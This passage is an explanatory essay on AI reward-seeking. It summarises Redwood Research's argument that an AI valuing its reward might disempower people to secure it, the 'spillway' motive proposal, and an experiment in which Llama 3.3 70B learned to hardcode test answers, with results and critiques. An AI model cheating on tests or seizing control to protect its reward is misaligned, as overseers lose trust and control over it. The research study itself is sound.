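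A controller that actually values the signal has its own reason to interfere, because controlling the signal is the surest way to keep it high. Redwood Research expects this to become the main danger at very high levels of capability. An AI that wanted only a secure reward might disempower people because they are unpredictable, and relying on their goodwill would be riskier than taking control. How soon taking control becomes attractive depends partly on how much of its work the AI regards as one episode. A model that receives its score after building one training environment has little time to take control, whereas one that treats its whole deployment as one episode has much more.

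These objections limit the claim to cases where corrections and false instructions arrive by the same channel and look alike. In those cases, no policy can accept every correction and reject every false instruction. In other cases, the operator can correct the controller, and the intruder can misdirect it, by other means.

### Channelling reward-seeking into a spillway

In April 2026, Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposed using this dependence while limiting who can exploit it. The name refers to a dam's spillway, which gives excess water a safe way out. If flawed training rewards would teach a model to cheat, developers could give it a mild motive beforehand, so that training strengthens that motive instead of a more dangerous one, such as a desire for power.

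The proposed motive is a wish to score well on the current task. The score is like the grade a piece of work deserves under the teacher's rules, so changing a number in the gradebook does not affect it. During training, the score equals the reward. In deployment, developers tell the model that it will receive the maximum score whatever it does. This satisfies the wish, so the model's other motives, which the developers hope are good, should then decide its behaviour.

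The motive has to be easy to satisfy and limited to the current task. The model also has to rely on what developers tell it about scores but ignore scores that outsiders offer. These last two requirements conflict unless the model can tell developers and outsiders apart. The closest Redwood comes to a solution is a "trusted information" section in the prompt, reserved for statements that are literally true. During training, developers would occasionally change the reward, for example by inverting it, and announce the change in this section so that the model learns to rely on it. The section's security depends on the software that controls who can write in it.

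*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* (2026) tested the idea on Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents about PRISM-4, a fictional assistant with the spillway motive. They then showed it 200 examples in which an unsatisfied PRISM-4 decided to cheat. Finally, they trained it with reinforcement learning on 93 programming problems, each with one faulty test that a correct program would fail. The model could see the tests, so it could get the reward by hardcoding the expected answers.

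During this training, the researchers told the model in the prompt that its wish for a score was unsatisfied. On ten new problems, they told it that the score would be 1 regardless. For comparison, they tried *inoculation prompting*, which means telling a model to cheat during training so that it associates cheating with the instruction instead of cheating habitually.

| Method | Cheating on new problems |
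|---|---|
| Spillway, with the 200 examples | About 10% |
| Spillway, documents only | About 100% |
| Best general instruction to cheat | About 50% |
| Instruction that named the exact cheat | About 0% |

The spillway beat the general instruction, but the comparison was unfair because the models with inoculation prompts received no preparation before reinforcement learning. The 200 examples also used the same kind of cheat that reinforcement learning later rewarded, and developers often won't know in advance which kind that will be. Before reinforcement learning began, the examples had already raised cheating to about 40 percent when the prompt said the model was unsatisfied, though it stayed near zero when the prompt said the model was satisfied. The model therefore had less cheating left to learn. A reader of the post asked whether the synthetic documents contributed anything, which a run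 with the examples but no documents could show.

The model had not fully adopted the intended motive either. When unsatisfied, it cheated even on simple problems with correct tests, where an honest program would have earned the same score. Because every training problem was faulty, training taught the model nothing useful, so leaving it untrained would have worked best. The experiment cannot show whether a satisfied model would still work hard, which is one of Redwood Research's own concerns. A model that learned its skills in pursuit of a score may stop trying once the score is guaranteed. Developers could offer a higher score for better work, but that would give the model a reason to cheat again.

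The experiment also did not test whether an outsider could revive the model's satisfied motive. For example, no one told the model that its guaranteed score had been withdrawn, or that someone else would score its work by different rules.
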